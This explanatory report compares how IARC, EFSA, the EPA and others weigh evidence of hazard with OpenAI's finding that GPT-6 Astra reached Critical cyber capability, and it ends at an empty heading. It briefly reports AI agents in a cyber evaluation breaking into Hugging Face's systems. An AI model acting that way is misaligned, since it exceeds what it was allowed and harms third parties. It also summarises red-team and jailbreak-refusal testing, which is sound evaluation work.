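# Weighing evidence of hazard in toxicology, cancer classification and medicine, and what it offers for judging dangerous AI capabilities

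## What do a carcinogen classification and an AI capability determination have in common?

Hazard assessment means judging from scientific evidence whether something can cause a particular harm. Public bodies have done this for chemicals, radiation, foods and medicines for more than half a century, usually with studies that differ in kind and partly disagree. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made similar judgments before releasing a model, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. In both fields, a group of experts has to turn mixed results into one official conclusion that other people then act on.

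A *hazard* is the ability of a thing to cause a given harm under some circumstances. A *risk* is the probability and size of that harm under actual conditions of exposure or use. Drain cleaner burns the throat of anyone who drinks it, so it is the same hazard in a locked shed as in a lemonade bottle on the kitchen table. The risk is tiny in the shed but high on the table, where someone could mistake it for lemonade. For an AI model, the hazard is what the model could do with the right tools and no protections. The risk also depends on who gets access, which requests the model refuses and how closely anyone monitors it.

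### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after a month of public statements about how dangerous the model might be. The standard for judging the danger was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety policy that sets *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous capability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. The policy has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A *capability determination* is a formal conclusion about whether a model has reached one of these thresholds.

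A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and build working attacks on them without human help. It must do this for flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", where hardened means having extra defences against attack. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

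When OpenAI wrote this policy, it argued that its models had so far been safe to deploy in these areas because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to pose severe risks. This is an *inability argument*, the claim that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. The argument is convenient for developers because they don't have to show that any safeguard works, but they can rely on it only while tests continue to support it.

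For Critical cyber capability it lasted until 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level. The evidence it gave was thin. OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments that it did not describe, and it published no scores and named no tests. It still paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls, and it put monitors on every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions with tools). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary" and said that the company would revise the framework itself.

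OpenAI announced the determination on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and this time it gave results. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with automatic scoring) built from known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI did not fully trust the score, because the flaws might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model two days later, gives an example of why. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different historical flaw in V8 and exploited that instead.

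OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. This is better evidence than the perfect score, though it still concerns only one component of one browser.

The results closest to the threshold came from runs against real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas or steering it. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate run, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system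 and gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, ran Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and no solution to any of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold concerns hardened targets, so these failures are hard to reconcile with the results for the browser and the operating system. Test conditions may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked in closed environments without public internet access. The two teams may also have meant different things by "hardened".

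So OpenAI went from two hardened products to "many", which the threshold does not define by number. That step is a judgement, and it seems reasonable, since both products are widely deployed and well defended, and Irregular's list of successes adds mobile phones and cloud databases. But someone who gave more weight to Irregular's failures could have stayed at "cannot rule out" without making any obvious mistake. On 5 November OpenAI gave the same rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company credited the model with finding 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and helping to build working attacks on 588 unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. These larger numbers do not quite remove the difficulty, because the flaws are still in only two pieces of software.

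### Who judges chemicals and medicines

Older institutions have written rules for this kind of step, from a handful of unlike results to a conclusion that others can use.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes groups of scientists to judge whether an agent can cause cancer in humans. An agent may be a chemical, a virus or an occupation, such as working as a painter. Health authorities use the results in their own risk assessments and in decisions about prevention, according to the preamble to the IARC *Monographs* (IARC, 2019).

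This report refers repeatedly to three regulators. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) licenses pesticides and can restrict industrial chemicals. Its staff assess both what harm a substance can do and how much of it people are exposed to, and the agency then writes rules that manufacturers must follow. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in the food chain, such as those from additives and pesticide residues, and advises the European Commission and the member states, which make the decisions. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) administers much of the European Union's chemicals law. Its scientific committee gives opinions on how to classify hazardous substances, and the Commission can make those classifications binding on every company that sells the substances.

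In medicine, the GRADE working group began in 2000 as an international collaboration of clinicians and specialists in research methods. It developed a system for rating how much to trust the evidence about a treatment or test. Panels that write clinical guidelines, including the World Health Organization's, use the ratings when they decide what to recommend.

These bodies share some vocabulary. An *evidence stream* is a set of studies of one kind, which assessors judge as a whole before combining it with others. *Weight of evidence* means judging several lines of evidence together by their reliability, relevance and consistency. One good study of the right question can outweigh a dozen poor ones, so counting studies is not enough. OpenAI did something similar when it discounted the perfect ExploitBench score and relied on the runs against real products.

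### The best evidence is the hardest to get

IARC considers three streams of evidence. Human studies compare cancer rates among people with different exposures. Animal studies look for tumours in exposed animals, mostly rats and mice. Mechanistic studies examine the biological steps by which an agent might lead to cancer, such as damage to DNA.

The four main kinds of evidence about AI capabilities are benchmarks, expert red-teaming, uplift trials and incidents. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous performance out of a model, as OpenAI's specialists did with the browser. An *uplift trial* is an experiment that compares how people perform a task with and without access to an AI model. Incidents are cases in which a model has contributed to real harm. These four kinds can be roughly matched with the cancer streams by what each kind of study observes.

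| What the study observes | Cancer | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| The harm itself, where it matters | Cancer in exposed people | Incidents |
| Something close to the whole harm, in a stand-in | Tumours in laboratory animals | Expert red-teaming on real products in a laboratory; uplift trials on a harmless substitute task |
| Steps on the way to the harm | Mechanistic studies | Benchmarks |

ExploitBench shows why benchmarks belong in the bottom row. It gives credit for 16 intermediate achievements, from reaching the flawed code to running commands of the attacker's choice, much as a laboratory might trace an agent's effects from its first contact with a cell. Uplift trials are harder to place because they test people, as human studies do, but the experimenters cannot let anyone finish a real weapon. Their relevance also depends on the threshold. They bear directly on OpenAI's High level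 for biology, which concerns help to novices, and much less on a cyber level defined by what a model does unaided.

Evidence gets scarcer towards the top of the table. The first common reason IARC lists for calling human evidence "inadequate" is that there are no human data. Researchers may not test a suspected carcinogen by giving it to people, and many cancers take decades to appear. Good human evidence therefore tends to arrive after many people have been exposed and some have fallen ill.

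The Astra evidence shows the same pattern. OpenAI's system card describes six sets of automated cyber tasks, with nearly 1,400 tasks in total, but reports expert-led results for only two hardened products. Benchmark tasks are easy to repeat, whereas a run against a real browser occupies experts for a day or more. If the run succeeds, they also have to report the vulnerability to the maintainers and keep it secret until it is fixed.

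There is almost no direct evidence of severe harm, partly because of how OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it tracks a capability only if the feared outcome is out of reach with existing tools and without frontier AI. Direct evidence of such an outcome would come only from the catastrophe itself, so OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. Smaller incidents do occur. That summer, AI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so the break-in was only indirect evidence about it, much as a study of one solvent is indirect evidence about chemically related ones.

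### Three questions

The best evidence is usually missing, so assessors have to state both their conclusion and how confident they are in it. They therefore need to consider separately how strong the evidence is, how large the hazard is, and what should be done about it.

IARC answers only the first question. Its categories grade the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, and the words "probably" and "possibly" in their names have no quantitative meaning. A weak carcinogen with strong evidence from human studies will rank above a potent one that scientists have barely studied. IARC does not recommend regulation, which it leaves to governments. By contrast, a guideline panel that uses GRADE estimates the size of a treatment's effect, rates its certainty in that estimate at one of four levels, and then makes a recommendation as a separate step.

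In OpenAI's policy the word "Critical" answers the second question, since it names a size of hazard. The strength of the evidence appears only in the verbs. Astra went from "cannot rule out" through "may meet" to "meets" in 25 days, and the level under discussion was the same throughout. OpenAI has no named grades for this, so a reader has to guess how much better the evidence must be for one phrase than for another. (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes comparable determinations about chemical and biological weapons.)

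On the third question, the framework ties action to the level. For a model at Critical in cybersecurity, the 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Events in August and September show how far action can diverge from the strength of the evidence. OpenAI paused work on Astra when it had only a few days of preliminary results. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing the model on 3 September, by which time its evidence of the hazard was strongest.

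The release was consistent with the determination of 1 September because it rested on a claim about risk. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the chance of severe harm, partly because Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone could fully accept the determination and still think the release was a mistake. They would be disputing whether a 91.5% refusal rate is good enough and whether the other layers of protection would stop the requests Astra didn't refuse.

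## How does IARC turn three kinds of evidence into one category?

IARC gives its experts less freedom than OpenAI had when it decided whether two hardened products could count as "many". The experts follow IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook for the *Monographs* in which the agency publishes its evaluations. They first grade the human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately, using a short list of defined terms. Then they look up the combination of grades in a table to find which of four categories applies: carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (Group 2A), possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) or not classifiable (Group 3).

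Finding the right row in a table takes no expertise. Nearly all the judgement goes into the grades.

IARC announces an agent for review about a year before the experts meet. IARC's *Preliminary List of Agents* (2025) named cannabis smoking on 20 October 2025, for a meeting that opened in Lyon on 3 November 2026. IARC chooses each working group's members for their knowledge of the subject and lack of conflicts of interest, and they meet for about eight days. They generally consider only publicly available studies. Subgroups review the human, animal and mechanistic studies and propose a grade for each kind of evidence. The full group then debates the proposals and can change them before the chair suggests a category. IARC asks for consensus, meaning broad agreement but not necessarily a unanimous vote.

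### Human studies

Almost all the human evidence is observational, which means that researchers study exposures they did not arrange. A cohort study follows a group of people and compares cancer rates between those with more and less exposure. A case–control study starts with people who have cancer and compares their past exposure with that of people who don't. In either design, something other than the agent may explain a link between exposure and cancer. IARC sorts these other explanations into three kinds:

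- *Chance*: a small study can show a difference that a larger one would not.
- *Bias*: the way researchers choose participants or collect information can distort the result. People with cancer may search their memories harder than healthy people do, for example.
- *Confounding*: some other cause of cancer may go along with the exposure. Workers who handle a solvent may also smoke more than other people.

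The evidence is *sufficient* if studies show a positive association and the working group can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". It is *limited* if a causal explanation is credible but the group can't rule out all three. It is *inadequate* if there are no studies, or if they are too poor, inconsistent or imprecise to support a conclusion either way. A fourth grade, *evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity*, requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure and consistently find no association.

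IARC lists what should raise confidence, but it doesn't put a number on "reasonable confidence" and warns against using the possible errors as a checklist. A large increase in risk is harder to blame on confounding than a small one. It also helps if studies of different designs agree and if risk rises with exposure. A single study of one population is almost never enough.

IARC (2024) found sufficient evidence that acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make synthetic fibres and plastics, causes lung cancer. The best study followed a large group of workers and found more lung cancer deaths among those with higher exposure. The increase persisted in several extra analyses designed to rule out biases, and a large case–control study and several smaller cohorts had similar findings. For bladder cancer, the increase appeared in only some of the large study's analyses, and the working group graded that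 evidence as limited. IARC bases the category on the cancer with the highest grade, so it placed acrylonitrile in Group 1.

### Animal studies

Animal evidence is sufficient if an agent causes more malignant tumours, or an appropriate mix of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can also be enough if both males and females develop more tumours. In exceptional cases, an increase in only one sex is enough, for instance when the tumours are of a very unusual type or appear at a very unusual age.

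The evidence is limited if it suggests an effect but falls short of these conditions, for example because the agent caused only benign tumours. It is inadequate if the studies have major flaws or don't exist. It suggests a lack of carcinogenicity if well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species find no effect.

IARC relies on animal evidence because most human carcinogens that have been adequately tested in animals caused tumours in at least one species. It acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every agent that causes cancer in animals also does so in people, but it treats such an agent as a potential human hazard unless there is good reason not to. The tumours need not appear in the same organ in animals and people.

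### Ten key characteristics

IARC once had no accepted way to search for mechanistic studies, and different working groups covered different topics. Smith and colleagues (2016) reviewed the agents IARC had placed in Group 1 in its first 100 volumes and found that they often have one or more of ten properties. IARC now uses these *key characteristics* to organise the mechanistic evidence.

| An agent with this characteristic... | In plain terms |
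|---|---|
| Is electrophilic, or becomes so in the body | It readily forms bonds with DNA and proteins |
| Is genotoxic | It damages DNA |
| Alters DNA repair or causes genomic instability | Cells fix damage badly, or their DNA changes unusually often |
| Induces epigenetic alterations | Genes switch on or off without a change in the DNA sequence |
| Induces oxidative stress | Reactive forms of oxygen build up and damage cells |
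| Induces chronic inflammation | Tissue stays inflamed for a long time |
| Is immunosuppressive | It weakens the immune system |
| Modulates receptor-mediated effects | It mimics or blocks signals such as hormones |
| Causes immortalization | Cells go on dividing past their normal limit |
| Alters cell proliferation, cell death or nutrient supply | Cells multiply too much or survive when they should die, or their blood supply changes |

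The experts use the list as a set of headings, gather the studies under each one, and judge whether those studies together show that the agent has that property. This guards against the common mistake of settling on one theory of how a chemical works and looking only for studies relevant to it.

An agent doesn't need all ten characteristics. Ethylene oxide, a gas used for sterilising equipment, owes its classification largely to DNA damage. But having one characteristic doesn't prove that an agent causes cancer. Harmless substances can also cause oxidative stress, so IARC is cautious about that property unless others accompany it. This caution should arguably extend to the whole list. Smith and colleagues derived it from known carcinogens, so it shows what carcinogens have in common but not how many harmless substances share those properties.

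Mechanistic evidence is *strong* if results agree across several different experimental systems and make sense as a whole, which usually takes a substantial number of studies in mammals. It is *limited* if the studies cover a narrow range or contradict one another for no clear reason. It is *inadequate* if the studies are few, of doubtful quality or negative. "Strong" describes the evidence, not the size of the effect, so there can be strong evidence that a chemical damages DNA slightly.

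When the evidence for key characteristics is strong, the experts also record where it comes from. The best source is people exposed to the agent, followed by human cells or tissues in a laboratory, then other experimental systems such as live rodents.

### From grades to a category

These are IARC's rules for combining the grades. "Key characteristics" is shortened to KCs.

| Category | Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
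|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Sufficient | Any | Any |
| Group 1 | Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong for KCs in exposed humans |
| Group 2A | Limited | Sufficient | Strong for KCs in human cells or experimental systems; or limited; or inadequate |
| Group 2A | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong for KCs in human cells or tissues |
| Group 2A | Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong for KCs, from any source |
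| Group 2A | Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A |
| Group 2B | Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate |
| Group 2B | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong for KCs in experimental systems only; or limited; or inadequate |
| Group 2B | Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong for KCs, from any source |
| Group 2B | Limited | Sufficient | Strong that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans |
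| Group 3 | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans |
| Group 3 | All other combinations | | |

Most of the rows for 2A and 2B follow from how many of three findings an agent has: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence of key characteristics. An agent generally goes in 2B with one of these findings and in 2A with two, as long as at least one of the two involves exposed humans or human cells or tissues.

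Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats and mice and damages DNA in their cells, but nobody has studied it in people or in human cells. It has two of the three findings, but it stays in 2B because both come from animals. Strong evidence of the same DNA damage in human cells would move it to 2A. If the strong evidence came from exposed people, the chemical could go into Group 1 even with no studies of cancer in humans.

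An agent can also reach 2A through its chemical class, separately from this count. It needs no cancer studies of its own if there is strong mechanistic evidence that it belongs with agents already in Group 1 or 2A. That evidence can include a similar structure, or similar biological activity even when the structures are quite different.

IARC also discounts tumours that arise in a way that can't happen in humans. Male rats, for example, make a protein that builds up in the kidney when certain chemicals bind to it, and the damage can lead to tumours. Humans don't make this protein. If there is strong evidence for such a mechanism, the experts set aside the tumours at that site and judge whether the tumours elsewhere are still sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. If they aren't, the animal evidence no longer counts towards 2A or 2B. If no other evidence supports a higher category, the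 agent goes into Group 3, which often means that its potential to cause cancer is unknown. IARC no longer has a category for agents that probably do not cause cancer.

### Exceptions and disagreement

A working group can "exceptionally" choose a different category from the one the table gives for its grades, if it provides a clear rationale. IARC allows this because it accepts that its framework "may not encompass all factors relevant to a particular evaluation". It doesn't define what counts as exceptional or limit how far the group may move an agent, so the only check on the group is that its reasons are public.

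Disagreement is harder for an outsider to see. When members differ substantially over how to interpret the science, the category still reflects the consensus. The published volume may summarise the alternative interpretations, with the reasons and level of support for each. But the summary is optional, and IARC doesn't release the working drafts, saying they could misrepresent the consensus. If a volume records no dissent, readers can't tell whether everyone agreed or a few members gave way.

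### Talc

In June 2024, 29 experts from 13 countries evaluated talc, a mineral used in products such as body powder, paint and paper. IARC published the grade for each kind of evidence and the main reasons for it.

Many human studies had found more ovarian cancer among women who reported using body powder in the genital area. The association was consistent, but the experts saw two other possible explanations. Some talc contains asbestos, which is known to cause ovarian cancer, and women with cancer might have reported their powder use differently from women without it. Studies of pulp and paper workers also found higher rates of ovarian cancer, but they included few cases, and the workers may have been exposed to asbestos. The experts graded the human evidence as limited.

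The animal evidence came from one species. Female rats that inhaled talc developed more malignant tumours of the lung and the adrenal medulla (the inner part of a gland above the kidney), and males developed more benign and malignant tumours of the adrenal medulla. The experts graded this evidence as sufficient because a single good study had shown an effect in both sexes, and they noted that these adrenal tumours are rare. Under the rules, such a study "can" be enough, so a stricter group could have called the evidence limited.

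The experts' review of the mechanistic evidence concentrated on studies in which asbestos contamination was very unlikely. Talc caused chronic inflammation in several kinds of experimental system and affected how cells taken directly from human tissue grew and multiplied. The experts graded this evidence as strong. It partly addresses the concern about asbestos because it shows that talc itself has relevant effects, but it can't show that those effects caused the cancers in the human studies.

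Talc therefore had all three findings that count towards 2A, and any two would have been enough, so a critic could downgrade the rat study or reject the human studies altogether and the table would still give 2A. To reach Group 1 without better human cancer studies, talc would need strong evidence of key characteristics in people exposed to it.

### Smoked cannabis

IARC announced on 4 December 2026 that smoking cannabis is probably carcinogenic. Europa Press' *La OMS considera que fumar cannabis es probablemente cancerígeno* (2026) reports that 20 experts from 10 countries took part, including an invited specialist. Invited specialists have a conflict of interest, so IARC lets them contribute knowledge but excludes them from the evaluation. The evaluation covered smoke from minimally processed cannabis in joints, pipes or water pipes, but not vaporisers, edible cannabis, oils or synthetic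 cannabinoids.

The experts graded the human evidence as limited because of an association between cannabis and testicular germ-cell tumours, which start in the cells that produce sperm. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Risiko für Hodenkrebs*, they did not separate smoking from other ways of taking cannabis in the human cancer studies, because the great majority of users smoke it. This is reasonable, but it makes the already limited evidence on smoking somewhat less certain.

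The mechanistic evidence was strong, both in people exposed to cannabis and in experimental systems. Rhein-Zeitung quotes findings that users had more lung inflammation, more mucus and changes in the activity of immune genes, while good studies in mice found weaker immune responses to infection. These findings fit two of the key characteristics, chronic inflammation and immune suppression.

None of the findings quoted there concerns the testicles. IARC's rules don't require the mechanism and the tumour to involve the same organ, and an agent that weakens the immune system could plausibly promote cancer in many organs. But the two streams of evidence support each other less than they would if users' testicular tissue showed the same changes.

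The press accounts don't give a grade for the animal evidence, but we can infer the likely grade from the table. Strong evidence in exposed humans and sufficient evidence in animals together lead to Group 1. Cannabis went into Group 2A, so the animal evidence was probably less than sufficient. This isn't certain, because the text beside the table says only that Group 1 "may" apply in this case, and the experts can make exceptions.

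If the inference is right, smoked cannabis's classification is less stable than talc's, because it has only two of the three findings and needs both. A critic who rejected either the human or the mechanistic evidence would put it in 2B, while one good set of animal studies could move it to Group 1. Cazeneuve (2026), in *Fumar cannabis es “probablemente cancerígeno”, según una nueva revisión de la OMS*, reports that the full evaluation will appear in Volume 143 of the *Monographs*, which should settle how the animal evidence was graded. Until then, most people will see only the label "2A", which talc and cannabis share.

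### Strong evidence of a small effect

Critics of IARC have mostly objected that the label also leaves out how much cancer an agent causes. Group 2A includes the weedkiller glyphosate, night-shift work, red meat and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in chips and toast. IARC itself warns that agents in the same group may carry very different risks.

Potency affects the category only by making an increase in risk easier to detect. IARC can still put a weak carcinogen in Group 1 with potent ones once enough good studies show that it causes cancer.

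Processed meat, such as bacon and ham, is the best-known example. IARC placed it in Group 1 in 2015 because there was sufficient evidence that it causes bowel cancer. That put it alongside tobacco. At the time IARC cited an estimate that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. It also cited estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from smoking. The evidence for both hazards is sufficient, but one causes roughly thirty times as many deaths as the other. (When the US government attacked IARC in June 2026, it complained about "equating red meat to tobacco products", as Legal Newsline's *U.S. govt denounces WHO agency whose work fuels lawsuits* reports. Red meat is in a lower group than tobacco, so processed meat would have been the better example.)

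In 2016 the toxicologist Alan Boobis and colleagues argued in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that this kind of classification is out of date. In their view, it comes from a 1970s belief that chemicals divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens, and it now puts processed meat in the same group as mustard gas. They thought its results included needless health scares, wasted money and the loss of useful products. They wanted assessors to consider hazard, dose and people's actual exposure together, and to publish a conclusion about risk.

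IARC's defence is that someone has to identify a hazard before anyone can estimate its risk. Its preamble gives two reasons for naming hazards even when the risk looks low in some settings: many people may be exposed at low levels, and in many populations the level of exposure is unknown. Waiting for good exposure data from every country would delay publication much longer, and a risk estimate for one country might not hold in another.

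This is a good reason to keep the two tasks separate, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how people read the categories. On the day of the cannabis announcement, a subheading in *La OMS califica el cannabis fumado como probablemente cancerígeno* (Lado Alvela, 2026) placed the drug at the second-highest level of risk. IARC (2025) had already run a newsletter feature on how hazard identification "differs fundamentally from risk assessment". But IARC is partly responsible for the confusion, because "probably" and "possibly" sound like statements about the chance of getting cancer, and until 2019 the full title of the *Monographs* referred to carcinogenic "risks".

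The argument by Boobis and colleagues is strongest when a category reaches the public, or triggers a legal rule, without an estimate of risk. The obvious remedy is to publish the category and the risk estimate together, as the World Health Organization did for the sweetener aspartame in July 2023. The argument doesn't depend on any of IARC's grades being wrong, and the mustard gas comparison doesn't show that any are.

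IARC put aspartame in Group 2B. Three studies of people who drank artificially sweetened drinks provided limited evidence linking it to liver cancer in humans, and the animal and mechanistic evidence was also limited. On the same day the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which assesses the risk of additives at the levels people eat, kept its daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed it, depending on the amount in each can and assuming no aspartame from other food.

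JECFA also found the evidence of a link with cancer in humans not convincing. This is consistent with IARC's rating of "limited", which means that the experts could not rule out other explanations. Both committees thought that the link was unproven. IARC used its category to record that there was enough evidence to take the possibility seriously, and JECFA set a limit to tell people how much they could consume.

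Smoked cannabis has no such figure to go with its category. Cazeneuve reports that the evaluation can't yet show how the risk changes with dose, regular use or years of smoking.

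## How do chemical regulators weigh evidence when no table decides?

IARC can use a table because it asks the same question about every agent and sorts the evidence into the same three kinds. Many regulators can't do this. EFSA's experts assess food additives, pesticides and crop pests, and no single table would cover them all. EFSA's rules set out the steps of an assessment and what the experts must write down, but the experts decide how much each study counts.

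### EFSA's procedure

*Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) sets out three steps for all of EFSA's scientific assessments.

The experts first *assemble* the evidence. They search for relevant studies, choose which to use, and sort them into *lines of evidence*, which can be as broad as IARC's evidence streams or much narrower. They also list the relevant studies they left out, so they can later consider whether including them would have mattered.

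They then *weigh* the evidence by judging how reliable and how relevant it is. *Reliability* is how closely a study's findings match the truth about whatever it measured. *Relevance* is how much the study would help to answer the question if it were completely reliable. Suppose the question is whether a sweetener harms children. A carefully run rat study is reliable but has limited relevance, while a survey based on parents' memories is relevant but less reliable. Adding more rats would make the rat study more precise, but no more relevant to children.

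Finally, they *integrate* the evidence, which means checking its *consistency* (whether the findings are compatible). A well-defined question has only one correct answer, so if the rat study finds harm and the survey doesn't, the experts need to explain why. The survey may have missed the harm, or rats may be more sensitive than children. The sweetener might also harm only children with a particular illness, in which case the experts should split the question in two. They shouldn't dismiss a study just because it disagrees with the others.

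Some lines of evidence answer different parts of a question, so experts can't average them as they could two surveys of the same illness. To estimate the risk a sweetener poses to children, for example, they need to know both how toxic it is and how much of it children eat. Excellent data on consumption can't make up for poor data on toxicity.

EFSA's experts can choose from four kinds of methods. They can discuss the studies and reach a professional judgement, apply a list of criteria for causation, use a rating scheme such as IARC's or GRADE, or calculate an answer statistically. Hardy and colleagues prefer calculation where it suits the evidence, but they warn that it can miss some errors. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, usually captures only the errors that make those results vary. If every study has the same bias, the pooled result will look precise but be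 wrong.

The experts should conclude with the range of answers that remain possible and how probable they are, in numbers if they can. Hardy and colleagues point out that if the experts can't give any number, each probability could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and they should consider whether the evidence supports any conclusion at all. The experts also shouldn't reduce the range to a single answer unless they have agreed with the decision-makers how much support is enough, which is partly a policy question.

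The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that helps its members assess chemicals in compatible ways, has drawn up a shorter list. OECD's *Guiding Principles and Key Elements for Establishing a Weight of Evidence* (2019) has five principles:

- State the hypothesis and the possible alternatives.
- Follow a documented, step-by-step procedure that covers all the evidence.
- Deal with uncertainty, including uncertainty from missing data.
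- Consider how bias could enter at each stage.
- Explain the decision clearly enough for other people to reproduce or dispute it.

Most of this is close to EFSA's procedure, but the OECD puts more stress on deciding at the outset how much uncertainty to accept. A regulator that is only choosing chemicals for further study can tolerate many mistakes. But a chemical it sets aside may never get a second look, so the decision to set one aside needs a low chance of error in either direction. Assessors who set the acceptable level of uncertainty after seeing the evidence can, even unintentionally, choose one that gives the answer they expected.

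### Hill's considerations and Klimisch scores

Neither procedure includes instructions for recognising a cause or a good study. To identify causes, many assessors use a list from a 1965 lecture by Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer.

| Hill's consideration | What an assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Strength | A large difference in disease between exposed and unexposed people |
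| Consistency | The same finding in different places and kinds of study |
| Specificity | A link with one particular disease or group of people |
| Temporality | Exposure before disease |
| Biological gradient | More disease at higher exposure |
| Plausibility | A believable biological mechanism |
| Coherence | No serious conflict with what is known about the disease |
| Experiment | Less disease after people remove the exposure |
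| Analogy | Similar effects from a similar cause |

Hill gave the items on his list no weights and set no pass mark, and he thought none of them could prove or disprove causation. Only temporality is logically necessary, since a cause can't come after its effect. Yet Hardy and colleagues note that people often see the items as minimum conditions. Asbestos would then fail on specificity, because it causes several different diseases. Adding up the items is no better, because plausibility, coherence and analogy all depend on current biological knowledge, and an assessor who ticks all three may be counting one reason three times.

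Regulators usually rate the quality of individual studies with a scoring system that Hans-Josef Klimisch and two colleagues at the chemical company BASF published in 1997. A study scores 1 if it is reliable without restriction, 2 if it is reliable with restrictions, 3 if it is not reliable, and 4 if the report has too little detail to judge. The top score generally goes to studies that follow an official test guideline and good laboratory practice, a set of rules on how laboratories plan, record and archive their work.

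The score quickly shows whether a laboratory worked to a recognised standard, but it doesn't show whether the study is relevant, and it can miss bias. For example, good laboratory practice doesn't require that the person looking for tumours be unaware of which animals received the chemical. The score also tends to favour studies that companies commission, since university laboratories seldom work under these rules.

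### The EPA's narrative

The EPA once had something close to IARC's table. Under its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986), staff graded the human and animal evidence and used the combination to put a chemical in a lettered group. The *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) replaced this with a single step, in which staff weigh all the evidence together and explain their conclusion in a narrative that includes one of five standard descriptors.

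| Descriptor | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Carcinogenic to Humans | Human studies convincingly show that the agent causes cancer |
| Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans | Tumours in more than one species, sex or organ, with or without human evidence |
| Suggestive Evidence of Carcinogenic Potential | A small increase in tumours in a single study |
| Inadequate Information to Assess Carcinogenic Potential | Few relevant studies, or equally good studies that conflict |
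| Not Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans | Good studies in two species find no effect, or the animal mechanism does not operate in humans |

These are examples, and staff can reach the same descriptor from quite different evidence, so the EPA presents a descriptor only as part of its narrative. A reader can look up why a chemical is described as "likely" to cause cancer, although a journalist can still quote the word without the reasons.

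In exceptional cases, the EPA can call an agent "Carcinogenic to Humans" without convincing human studies. It needs strong evidence linking human exposure to cancer or to early steps towards it, and extensive evidence of cancer in animals. Staff must also know the agent's *mode of action* in animals, which is the sequence of events from its first contact with a cell to a tumour, and have strong evidence that the same events would lead to cancer in people. Establishing a mode of action is more demanding than showing IARC's key characteristics, which are properties an agent can have without anyone knowing how they lead to cancer.

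The EPA can also give one chemical two descriptors. Its *Chemicals Evaluated for Carcinogenic Potential* (2024) lists the weedkiller acifluorfen sodium as likely to be carcinogenic at high doses and not likely to be at low doses. IARC has no way to record such a difference. Classifying by dose makes the distinction between hazard and risk less clear, but it partly answers the complaint by Boobis and colleagues that a hazard category gives no information about dose.

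### Default assumptions

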